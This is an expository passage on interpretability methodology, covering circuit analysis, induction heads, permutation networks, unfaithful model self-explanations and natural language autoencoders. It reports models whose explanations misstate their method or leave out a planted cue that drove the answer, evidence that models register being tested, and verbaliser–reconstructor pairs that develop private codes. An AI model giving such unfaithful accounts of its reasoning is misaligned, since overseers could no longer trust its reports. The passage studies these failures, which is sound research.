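If each attention head independently has a 5% probability of passing a test by chance, the probability that at least one passes is 46% for the 12 heads in one layer and more than 99.9% for all 144. On average, a search of all 144 would find about seven such heads, which is enough to draw as a circuit. The researcher can also choose the threshold. If the top five heads attend to verbs and the sixth to commas, a threshold just below the fifth gives a set containing only "verb heads".

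A researcher can correct for having searched many heads. If each of the 144 heads has to pass a test that it would pass by chance only 0.035% of the time, the risk of any false alarm stays below 5%, and the original data can be good evidence. Alternatively, the researcher can test the chosen heads on new sentences. But neither method corrects for the choice of name. The researcher can't adjust for the number of stories they would have accepted, because nobody knows that number. Preregistration deals with this by fixing the prediction before the test.

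### Looking at how the network developed

Naomi Saphra's essay on interpretability creationism, in The Gradient, suggests a network's training history as a further source of evidence. For centuries, Europeans thought that a bird that raised a cuckoo chick was a generous host. The story fitted what people saw at the nest, but became hard to believe only once they considered how the cuckoo's behaviour had evolved.

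Saphra argues that parts of a trained network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or may be side effects of training that never had a function. Someone who studies only the finished network can easily mistake either for a crucial component. Interventions help, but they can also create misleading effects.

In one of Saphra's examples, words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure have similar activations in some language models. This could mean that the model analyses grammar, or only that such words often occur together, as "football" and "match" do. She thinks the grammatical reading is more credible for some models because they learn short-range patterns early, and learn longer ones more easily when those can be built from short, familiar phrases.

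She also describes nearly making the mistake herself. Her co-authors had found that text classifiers trained from different random starting points fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that training had trapped the models in separate regions, but one cluster might have contained slower models that would later join the other. Checking earlier stages of training showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more settled in it, although some others moved to the cluster that generalised better.

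Saphra proposes repeating an analysis at several points in training, which takes little extra work. She accepts that causal claims need interventions, and that simple claims, such as that a neuron is active when some property is present, don't need a training history.

### Three accounts of the same small network

The best-documented case of an explanation being revised concerns a network that multiplies permutations. A permutation of five objects is one of the 120 ways to rearrange them, such as a particular shuffle of five cards. Doing one shuffle after another has the same effect as some single shuffle, called their product. The network takes two permutations and outputs their product. Each neuron in its single hidden layer adds a number that depends on the first permutation to a number that depends on the second, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

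Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to every permutation $a$ so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the product. Such an assignment is called a representation. On this account, the network gives a candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

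where $c^{-1}$ is the shuffle that undoes $c$, and tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If $c$ is correct, the three shuffles cancel out and the score is as high as it can be. The method of adding numbers by combining rotations is a special case in which every matrix is a rotation.

The evidence looked strong because two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's logits and almost all of the variation in how it encoded its inputs. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the hidden layer's activity that matched the main representation of the product, the network's loss (a measure of its error) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.8 expected from random guessing.

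The multiplication step had the weakest support. In the main group of neurons, the two inputs' matrices accounted for 76.7% of the variation and the product's matrix for 11.3%, while 12.1% matched none of them. Chughtai and colleagues found that removing the unmatched part didn't affect performance, and suggested it was a by-product of the multiplication. The ablation justified ignoring that part as a cause of the output, but it couldn't show how neurons that only add two numbers and replace negative sums with zero multiply matrices.

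Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. Plotting what went into the neurons, they noticed that each permutation's contribution to a neuron took only a few distinct values. Suppose the first shuffle moves the card in place 5 to place $i$, and the second moves the card in place $j$ to place 1. The numbers in one of their worked examples amount to a neuron that outputs

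$$\max\big(0,\; 2(i-j)\big)$$

If $i = j$, the same card makes both moves, so the product takes the card in place 5 to place 1, and the neuron outputs zero. It also outputs zero when $i$ is less than $j$, but a partner neuron with the signs reversed gives a positive output in that case. Their outputs add up to $2|i-j|$, which is zero only when $i = j$. Enough neurons of this kind, for different pairs of places, identify the product without multiplying any matrices. The set of all permutations that move the card in place 5 to place 1 is a coset.

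Stander and colleagues then re-examined the earlier evidence and proved that a network that counts the cosets shared by a candidate and the right answer also produces logits that correlate with the matrix formula, so the logits couldn't be used to distinguish between the accounts. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest representation, where each matrix is a single number.

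They also tested their account with interventions. If the cut-off at zero only loses information, replacing it with the absolute value should make each neuron a cleaner detector. When they made this change in 128 trained networks, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell by more than half. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this result.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on a network that they knew the coset account could not fit, and the results went in the same direction. The successful prediction is therefore weaker evidence for the coset account than it seems, because a prediction is good evidence for an account only if the result would have been unlikely had the account been false.

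Many sets of numbers cancel whenever $i = j$, but the network will make mistakes if its numbers nearly cancel for many other pairs too. Wu and colleagues also pointed out that the coset account doesn't explain why this network's numbers avoid that problem. Both earlier groups had described individual neurons correctly but had no precise account of how the neurons work together.

In the account that Wu and colleagues propose, the matrices act on a small set of vectors by swapping them around. For the main representation there are five vectors, which the matrices rearrange just as the permutations rearrange five cards. The network has neurons for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors $b$ and $b'$, and together they give a candidate $z$ for the product of $x$ and $y$ the score

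$$-\sum_{b,\,b'} b^\top \rho(x^{-1} z\, y^{-1})\, b' \,\max\big(0,\; a^\top(b - b')\big)$$

where $a$ is a fixed direction. The inputs and the candidate appear only in the combination $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which is the shuffle that leaves every card in place exactly when $z$ is right. It follows that if the network gets one pair of inputs right, it gets all 14,400 right.

They used this fact to turn the explanation into a proof about each trained network:

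1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which its correct answer beats every other answer.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs of inputs for which the margin is larger than the limit. The real network must be right on all of these.

A bad explanation can't produce a falsely high guarantee, because the real network would then be too far from the idealised one. Wu and colleagues tested this on 100 almost perfectly accurate networks. The coset account gave a guaranteed accuracy of 0% for every network. The new account gave at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to try every pair of inputs.

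The new account also gave no guarantee for roughly half of the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected these and found that many did not match the account, for instance because some of the 25 pairs were missing. Yet all 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier groups had reported, so checking only for those properties would have suggested that the researchers understood every network.

A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset account, though. To write a proof from it, Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst case for everything the account left unspecified, and they say some of those assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. The high guarantees are therefore much better evidence than the low ones.

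Their account also explained a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues, who had found that networks learned one representation far more often than another that used matrices of the same size. The smallest suitable sets have five vectors for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so the network needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Because the result was already known, explaining it is an accommodation by the traditional definition. By Hitchcock and Sober's definition, it is a prediction if nobody used the result to construct the account.

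### What induction heads explain

Language models can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "cat, cats; dog, dogs; tree," a model will usually continue with "trees". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) linked this ability to attention heads that copy repeated sequences. If "Mary Smith" appeared earlier and the current word is "Mary", an induction head attends to "Smith" and predicts it as the next word. The paper defined induction heads by this narrow behaviour and then argued that they play a major role in in-context learning generally.

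*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) described a different mechanism, in which some heads carry a compact summary of the task. Adding that summary to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without useful examples. Some, but not all, of these function-vector heads also behave like induction heads.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The heads that scored highest on each measure were mostly different, and in seven models the two sets didn't overlap. But the scores were related. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of heads.

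This relationship had misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top induction heads, the models did worse at learning from ten examples, as the standard story predicts. They then repeated the ablation but spared any head in the top 2% for function vectors. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as little damage as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage.

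They also found that researchers had used "in-context learning" to mean both accuracy on tasks like the plurals and how much better a model predicts the 500th word of a text than the 50th. The 2022 paper measured the second. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for that measure. The original finding about predicting later words may therefore be correct. The overfitting was in extending it to learning tasks from examples, a step that was easy to miss because both were called "in-context learning".

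Some details of the new story are also uncertain. Yin and Steinhardt identified function-vector heads by how much they raised the probability of correct answers in prompts with examples, but identified induction heads by where they attend in random text. Although the tasks used for choosing heads were separate from those used for testing them, the selection still favours function-vector heads when the two types are compared on learning from examples. Redundancy might also hide a contribution from induction heads.

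Yin and Steinhardt looked at training history, as Saphra recommends. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up carrying function vectors had high induction scores earlier. Induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism, or these heads may do both jobs and their induction scores fall as their attention spreads out. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first explanation but call it a conjecture, and suggest testing it by removing induction heads during training. Accuracy at learning from examples also began to rise when the induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads did, so a finding about finished models may not hold earlier in training.

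### How often the wording outruns the method

The finding by Joshi and colleagues that about half of 186 claims could be read as too strong comes from a pilot study. For each claim, an annotator recorded the rung of Pearl's ladder that the method could support and the rung that the wording implied. The size of the gap was

$$\max(0,\; \text{claim rung} - \text{method rung})$$

If a paper trained a probe and reported that the model "encodes" some concept, the method was on rung 1 and the claim on rung 3, a gap of two. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 41.1% had a gap of one rung and 12.4% a gap of two, for a total of 53.5% (95% confidence interval 44 to 63%). This rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps. It was highest in papers about discovering circuits, where it averaged 64%.

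The annotator was a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, working with human oversight. Joshi and colleagues then had seven language models, including the same one, classify all the claims again using fixed instructions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.66 for the method's rung and 0.56 for the claim's. The target, set in advance, was 0.6. All seven agreed on whether there was a gap for only 47.8% of the claims. The headline figure depends heavily on who does the coding, and how:

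| Coding | Claims with a gap |
|---|---|
| Main annotation | 53.5% |
| Main annotation, excusing purely conventional wording | 47.0% |
| Same model with fixed instructions | 41.9% |
| Lowest of the seven models | 34.4% |
| Highest of the seven models | 65.6% |

People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers and found that 84% needed no correction. But Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between language models is only weak evidence that the models are right, because they learned from much of the same text.

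A bigger difficulty is that the wording of the claims can be ambiguous. The instructions put "encodes" on the highest rung, so "may encode" also counted as a strong claim, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer other researchers puts "X encodes Y" on the lowest. By the checklist's standard, many of the largest gaps would disappear. "The circuit" may likewise mean only the circuit the researchers found. The study therefore can't show how many authors meant the stronger claim or how many of the claims are false. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the figure as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy.

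### The case for telling stories

Most hypotheses about networks start as stories about a pattern in the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe interpretability as a natural science that proceeds by conjecture and refutation. If that is right, a story that goes beyond the evidence is a normal first step. Joshi and colleagues agree, saying their checklist "is not meant to discourage exploratory work".

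Philosophers disagree about whether fitting a theory to known facts, which they call accommodation, is a fault. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, report considerable disagreement about how much successful prediction is worth, and Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that accommodation is better than prediction in one respect.

The history of the permutation networks supports this defence. Stander and colleagues found the cosets after the matrix account drew their attention to the representations. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's response to one input must have the form their own account describes if it has both of the properties reported earlier. Neither of the earlier accounts was right as a whole, but each contained a true observation that the final account depends on.

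Those stories were, however, specific enough to test. The claim that the network multiplies matrices implied what should happen in the hidden layer, so other researchers could look for it there and fail to find it. If Chughtai and colleagues had said only that the network "uses the structure of the group", they would have been right, but nobody would have had anything to check. A detailed story is therefore more useful than a cautious one at the start of an investigation, provided researchers say which details they have tested. Stander and colleagues similarly urge researchers to treat proposed mechanisms "as theories until they have been thoroughly tested".

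## Explanations written by language models

People often ask a language model why it gave an answer. Researchers also use language models to label features in other networks and to describe activations in prose. A model can write a coherent story about almost anything, so a plausible explanation is only weak evidence that the explanation is correct.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

In 2025, Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

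The attribution graph for the answer showed a different method, with two parallel pathways. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other found the exact last digit, using a feature that works like an entry in an addition table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers tested the table feature on a journal reference where the model had to work out the year. When they replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

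When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it carried the 1. This is wrong as a report of the pathways in its attribution graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* suggests that the model learned to add and to explain addition by separate processes. It learned to explain from training text that describes how people add. The explanation is still partly true, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9, and attribution graphs leave things out, so some carrying could have escaped notice. "How did you get that?" can also be a request for a justification, and carrying is a good one.

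### A cause that the explanation leaves out

An explanation can also mislead by omitting the real cause. Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in 2023 that models' written reasoning could systematically leave out a planted bias that had driven the answer. Eftekharizadeh borrowed this design in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) to study what happens inside a model when it explains an answer it has already given.

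The test used 2,116 multiple-choice questions. Each question followed a sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded that the answer was, for example, (C). The named answer was always wrong. The effect of this cue is how often the model picks the named option with the sentence minus how often it picks it without. The subtraction matters because the three main models chose that option about 22% of the time even without the sentence. The model then had to complete the sentence "Why did you choose (C)? Because".

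| Model | Effect of the cue (percentage points) | Explanations that cite the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 | 1.8% or less |

The explanations stopped after 48 tokens, so longer ones might have mentioned the expert. The models also had to defend the cued answer even when they had originally chosen another. This inflates Qwen3-8B's overall rate of citing the cue, because it cited the cue in 16.7% of explanations when it had resisted the cue and 3.1% when it had followed it.

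The models' explanations almost never cite the expert as a reason for the answer, but the cue may still affect what the models write. A person who hears that an expert agrees with them may likewise argue more confidently without mentioning the expert. The models may instead be making up reasons from the answer alone, which would produce the same transcript.

### Controls that remove the cue's identity

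Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for the cue's influence inside the run that produces the explanation, using three common kinds of evidence. Each had a control designed to resemble the real test but carry no information about which option the cue named.

The first kind of evidence is attribution, which ranks components by how much the output changes when a researcher ablates or patches them. A few components may account for most of the change because they carry the cue, or because they matter for writing any sentence. The control is a random set of components of the same type from the same layers. In one sample, the top components had 2.42 times the effect of the random set. In an independent check, the ratio was 1.85, below the minimum of 2.0 that Eftekharizadeh had set in advance, and the signal was too weak relative to its spread.

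One test for transport copies activations from the run in which the model answers into the run in which it explains. If the explanation changes, the activations may have carried the cue across, but almost any activations copied from elsewhere would disturb the run. The control therefore copies activations from a run in which the cue named a different wrong option. The original activations shifted the prediction by 0.194 on the study's scale, and those with the other cue shifted it by 0.189, so nearly all the effect was independent of which option the cue named. A more careful version kept every word in the same position and found a difference of −0.0017, with a confidence interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

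To measure recoverability, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that capture how activations differ when the cue names one option instead of another. In the three main models, these directions accounted for 94 to 97% of the variation in those differences on new questions. Eftekharizadeh then erased the activation's component along the relevant direction, or replaced it with its value under the other cue, and measured the effect on the first word of the explanation. A score of 1 meant that the intervention had the same effect as changing the cue in the prompt.

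There were two controls for this test: a random direction typical of the model's activations, and a direction fitted in exactly the same way after scrambling the labels that recorded which option each cue had named. If $\theta$ is the effect of the real direction and $\theta_0$ that of a control, the ratio

$$R = \frac{|\theta_0|}{|\theta|}$$

is the share of the effect that the control reproduces. To pass, the upper end of its confidence interval had to be below 0.5.

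The effect was largest in Llama-3.2-3B, where erasing the cue direction had 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. This was clearly larger than the effect of the random direction in all three repetitions, so a researcher who had used only that control would have reported a success. But the scrambled-label direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the cue direction's effect, with edits of about the same size.

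Erasing the scrambled direction probably also removes some information about the cue. The fit still combines real differences between activations under different cues, and most of the variation in those differences reflects which options the cues named. The control shows that most of the effect wasn't specific to the two options being compared, but it is weaker evidence that the effect was unrelated to the cue.

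In Qwen3-1.7B, the real direction had no detectable effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacement had a detectable effect of about 0.01%, but this failed the test against the controls.

Eftekharizadeh later tested Llama-3.2-1B under the same rules. It did pass, but only for replacement and with an effect of 0.00047. The real direction also changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled one and twelve times as much as the random one. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, a scrambled direction that was equally effective per unit of change would have produced only about 37% of the real direction's effect, so the real direction could have passed just because its edit was larger. Changing the cue also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer under discussion, so even a pass without these problems couldn't have shown whether the model was responding to the cue or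 to the agreement.

Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, a failed test supports only the verdict "not established". That verdict is right here, because the cue almost certainly reaches the explanation somehow. The scale for these scores depends on the prediction changing when the prompt names another option. The cue's words also remained in the prompt, so later parts of the run could use them directly and bypass the one position that Eftekharizadeh edited.

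### Reporting an internal state

Models seem able to report some of their internal states. In experiments Anthropic published in 2025, Jack Lindsey added the representation of a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) summarises the result as showing that models can sometimes report the injected concept. This is a better test than asking about addition, because the experimenter knows which concept the model should report. But injecting a concept is an unusual intervention, and a model may detect it through a mechanism that it doesn't use to describe its ordinary states.

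Eftekharizadeh cites further evidence for and against introspection in language models. Binder, Chua and colleagues found that a model predicts its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than another equally capable model does, which suggests that it has some information about itself that the other lacks. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set out conditions that any claim of introspection should meet, and found that earlier positive results fail against baselines that use only the input and against controls with changed labels.

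Even a model that can reliably report an injected concept may not be able to accurately explain why it gave an answer. It could correctly report that the concept "expert" is active, but not whether its answer would have been different without the expert.

### Labels for another network's features

A sparse autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, too many to label by hand. Researchers usually have a language model write the labels, then score each label by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other texts.

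The choice of those texts can make the score meaningless. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a feature that responds to two unrelated things, Socrates and Los Angeles, and fires on about 0.01% of tokens. About 90% of random 1,000-token samples would contain no token on which it fires. In those samples, predicting "inactive" for every token would be correct whether the label was "Socrates", "Los Angeles" or "volcanoes".

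Averaging the scores causes another problem, because features vary greatly in how much they contribute. Zhang and Wang measure a feature's share of the activity on an input $x$ as

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activity of feature $i$. Across hundreds of sparse autoencoders, most with thousands of features, the ten that fired most often typically supplied 7.8% of the activity, and in some cases more than 30%. The features with the largest shares also tended to be harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. An average that counts every feature equally can therefore look good while the labels are worst where they matter most.

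A perfect score would still show only that the label predicts when the feature is active. The OpenAI researchers who automated this procedure for GPT-2's neurons in 2023 acknowledged, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out, that the score can't separate what a neuron does from something that merely goes along with it. (Features of random networks can also get good labels, as the sparse-autoencoder experiments showed.)

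Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. It also fires in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal references where the volume number and the journal's founding year add up to the year of publication. A labeller that saw mostly references could call it a "journal citation" feature, and that label would predict the feature's activity well on other references but leave out the addition.

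A feature's label can be correct without specifying what the feature does. Given the code "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting "9", as they do by default, but they also help pass the 9 on to the multiplication. The label "4 + 5" would be correct whichever effect they had. Zhang and Wang therefore treat their criteria for good features as necessary but not sufficient for causal use, which depends on what later layers do with the feature in a particular context.

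### Translating activations into prose

Several methods turn an activation directly into words. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares three of them. The logit lens treats the activation as if it came from the last layer and lists the most likely next words. An activation oracle is a version of the model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural language autoencoder writes a short description of the activation without being asked a specific question.

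Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build a natural language autoencoder from two copies of the model. The first, the verbaliser, takes in an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate $R(z)$ of the original activation. Training reduces the average error

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \| h - R(z) \|^2 \right]$$

For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

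This objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first train the verbaliser to reproduce summaries of the preceding text, then penalise it for drifting from that style. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that success on this objective shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it explains the activation.

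Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions are causally connected to behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyming couplet, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. In about half of the attempts this changed the rhyme, usually to "mouse" or "house".

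That edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely, but another experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give an odd number, although its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made odd answers more common, even though the edit didn't specify a number.

The researchers take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker reading, in which the edit works like an extra instruction that even numbers are penalised. Both experiments also rely heavily on the reconstructor, which may be good at turning an English edit into an effective change in activations even when much of the original description is wrong.

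The same dispute arises over whether models know that they are being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 positions from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the description of any position indicated a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of these the model never mentioned a test in its output. Making the prompts more realistic never raised the rate and often lowered it. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something about the evaluations. But a state that represented only how artificial a prompt sounds would respond the same way, so the result doesn't establish that the model believed it was being tested.

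### Claims that the reconstruction doesn't need

The descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model has just read. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat through training while reconstruction improved. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several positions in the text were true more often than those that didn't. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and look for confirmation from other methods.

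Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on each claim. The test changes one claim $c$ in a description $z$ to a false alternative and calculates

$$\Delta(c) = r(z) - r(z_{\neg c})$$

where $z_{\neg c}$ is the changed description and $r$ is the quality of the reconstruction, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. A claim is "grounded" if changing it lowers the quality by more than a small threshold.

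In a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, the descriptions scored 0.84, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded (1.6% to 4.2%, depending on the threshold). The figure is a lower bound, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the test missed specific claims equally often, the true figure would still be only about 7.5%.

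The verbaliser seems to fill in names and quotations that suit the topic, probably because most of the details aren't in the activation. A probe recovered the gist of a passage about three times as accurately as its specific facts. The invented details don't lower the reconstruction score because the reconstructor doesn't use them. An ungrounded claim can still be true, but a good reconstruction score isn't evidence for it.

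Dingeto found that the verbaliser and reconstructor can develop private codes, in which the reconstruction depends on false statements. This happened in all five standard training runs using small artificial models whose activations had known contents. The verbaliser might write "key" whenever the object was a lamp, and the reconstructor would learn to treat "key" as "lamp". Dingeto exposed the codes by substituting a separately trained reconstructor, which reduced the share of coded claims that the reconstruction depended on from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their influence.

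Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported little sign of hidden codes in the Claude autoencoders, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. That test can detect a code that depends on exact wording, but it would miss one made of false statements, because a faithful paraphrase or translation preserves their meaning. Nobody has shown that the Claude autoencoders contain codes of this second kind, but the test doesn't rule them out.

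Dingeto's remedy is to train the model being explained, instead of the verbaliser. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear predictors during training that must read chosen facts from the model's activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}}$$

The first term rewards predicting text, the second rewards keeping the chosen facts readable, and $w$ sets their relative weight. In the artificial models, new verbalisers then stated these facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared.

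The results were weaker in Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. With RECAP, descriptions that said a particular word had appeared in the text were right 44% of the time, compared with 6% without it. The gap between grounded and true claims narrowed only from 0.42 to 0.33. An independent probe separated true claims from false ones better with RECAP, scoring 0.96 compared with 0.82 without it, where 0.5 is chance.

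RECAP works only for facts that someone chose in advance, and it has to be part of training, so it can't explain a model that already exists. It also makes information readable without making the model use it. When Dingeto patched the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

### When better reconstruction makes worse explanations

A verbaliser's descriptions can become less informative in some respects as reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the effect of further training in 12 runs on Qwen3-8B. Performance rose on every test during the first 100 steps. Over the next 400, reconstruction continued to improve, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible technique for solving a maths problem or to reveal when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest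 that such information may contribute little to reconstruction, so training replaces it with information that contributes more. Repeating the preceding text could also allow accurate reconstruction without explaining the activation.

They also tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Applying this reward for only the last 50 steps made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but applying it throughout made them vague and full of hedges, which is an easy way to avoid saying anything false. The reward also covers only claims that a judge can check against the text, which usually excludes claims about the model's reasoning.

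The descriptions can nevertheless reveal information that a model doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it did better when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. This shows that the activations contained usable clues, but not that the model had used them for anything.

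In another test, Bazzani and Mossing used planted cues. Qwen3-8B was given 30 questions with the right option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When it got the last question wrong, a judge read a description of its activations at the final square and decided whether the mark had caused the mistake. Accuracy improved early in training and then levelled off, and none of the new training methods helped much. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several methods of reading activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

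One possible reason is that an activation contains little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. To score the judge, Bazzani and Mossing had to check whether the mark had mattered by removing it and asking the question again.

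## Tests matched to each kind of failure

Removing a suspected cue and asking again is a good way to find out whether the cue mattered, but other failures need other tests. If a circuit leaves out a second sufficient pathway, for example, forcing that pathway to a different value would reveal the omission, but a comparison with random networks wouldn't. Classifying failures is useful because it matches each suspected failure with a test that could confirm it.

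| Failure | Question to ask | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Can another part do the same job? | Force the other parts to different values, and search for backups with the named part removed, as in conditional co-ablation | Backups that respond only to other inputs |
| Non-identifiability | Which rival explanations predict the same results? | Find an input or intervention on which the rivals disagree | Rivals that nobody has thought of |
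| Spurious correlates | Does the network use this information? | Compare with a null model, then change the information and watch the behaviour | Whether the change also altered something else |
| Misleading interventions | Does the effect travel by the network's normal route? | Compare with control edits of equal size, and block the same signal in ordinary runs | Dormant pathways that the controls don't activate |
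| Incompleteness and limited scope | How much of the computation does it cover, and on which inputs? | Score each input separately, then use new inputs that break the likely shortcuts | Inputs unlike any of those tested |
| Narrative overfitting | Which details could the results have refuted? | Predict a result for each detail and set the pass mark before looking | Every detail without a test of its own |

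The wording of a claim determines which rows apply. "A probe can read sentiment from layer 8" needs a null model if it is meant to attribute the probe's success to training. The intervention tests don't apply to it, because it isn't a claim about whether the network uses that information. "Layer 8 decides the sentiment" has to pass the tests in all six rows.

### Declaring the question

A test result is hard to interpret if readers don't know what the explanation was supposed to predict. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to declare the questions and their weights ($\mu$), the explanations they allowed ($\mathcal{E}$), and the measure of error ($D$). The expected error $L$ is then the average distance between the explanation's answers and the network's, weighted by $\mu$.

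The main faithfulness score for the name circuit fits this scheme. The only question was how strongly the model prefers the right name on average. The permitted explanations were sets of attention heads, and the error was the absolute difference between the circuit's average preference and the full model's, so $L$ was 0.46 logits. Asking about each sentence separately would have been a different task with a different $L$.

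The choice of questions can decide which explanation wins. In the network with two sufficient pathways, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} tied when the only question was what the network normally outputs. Suppose the input is 1 half of the time. Now add two questions, what happens when A is forced to 1 and when B is, and weight all three equally. The circuit {A} is wrong half of the time on the last question, so

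$$L(\{A\}) = \tfrac{1}{3}(0 + 0 + 0.5) \approx 0.17$$

{B} has the same error for the opposite reason, and only {A, B} still has no error. If some permitted explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. Asking fewer questions therefore can't make an explanation unique.

Besides these three choices, researchers following the scheme report the lowest error that any permitted explanation achieved, because a high figure means that none of them is adequate. They also report all the explanations that tie for the lowest error, a measure of uncertainty, a comparison with null models and a statement of scope. Estimating uncertainty takes little compute, since researchers can resample activations they have already stored. Interchange-intervention accuracy equals $1 - L$ for one particular choice of questions and error, but papers usually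 report it without a margin of error.

Researchers who declare these choices can still pick questions that favour the explanation they prefer, but readers can see that they have done so. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to find hypotheses, and doesn't call for every paper to use the notation.

### Comparing with networks that lack the mechanism

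A null model is a network or set of labels that lacks the claimed mechanism. The researcher analyses $B$ of them by exactly the same method as the real network and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of nulls scoring at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

Each extra 1 counts the real network as one more draw. If the real network were no different from the nulls, it would be equally likely to have any rank among the $B + 1$ draws.

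Suppose a probe scores 0.87 on the trained network, and the best of 20 nulls scores 0.81. Then $p = 1/21$, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one null had reached 0.88, $p$ would be $2/21$, or about 0.095. With 20 nulls, the trained network therefore has to score higher than all of them to meet the threshold. With 100, up to four nulls can score higher than the trained network, because $5/101$ is about 0.0495.

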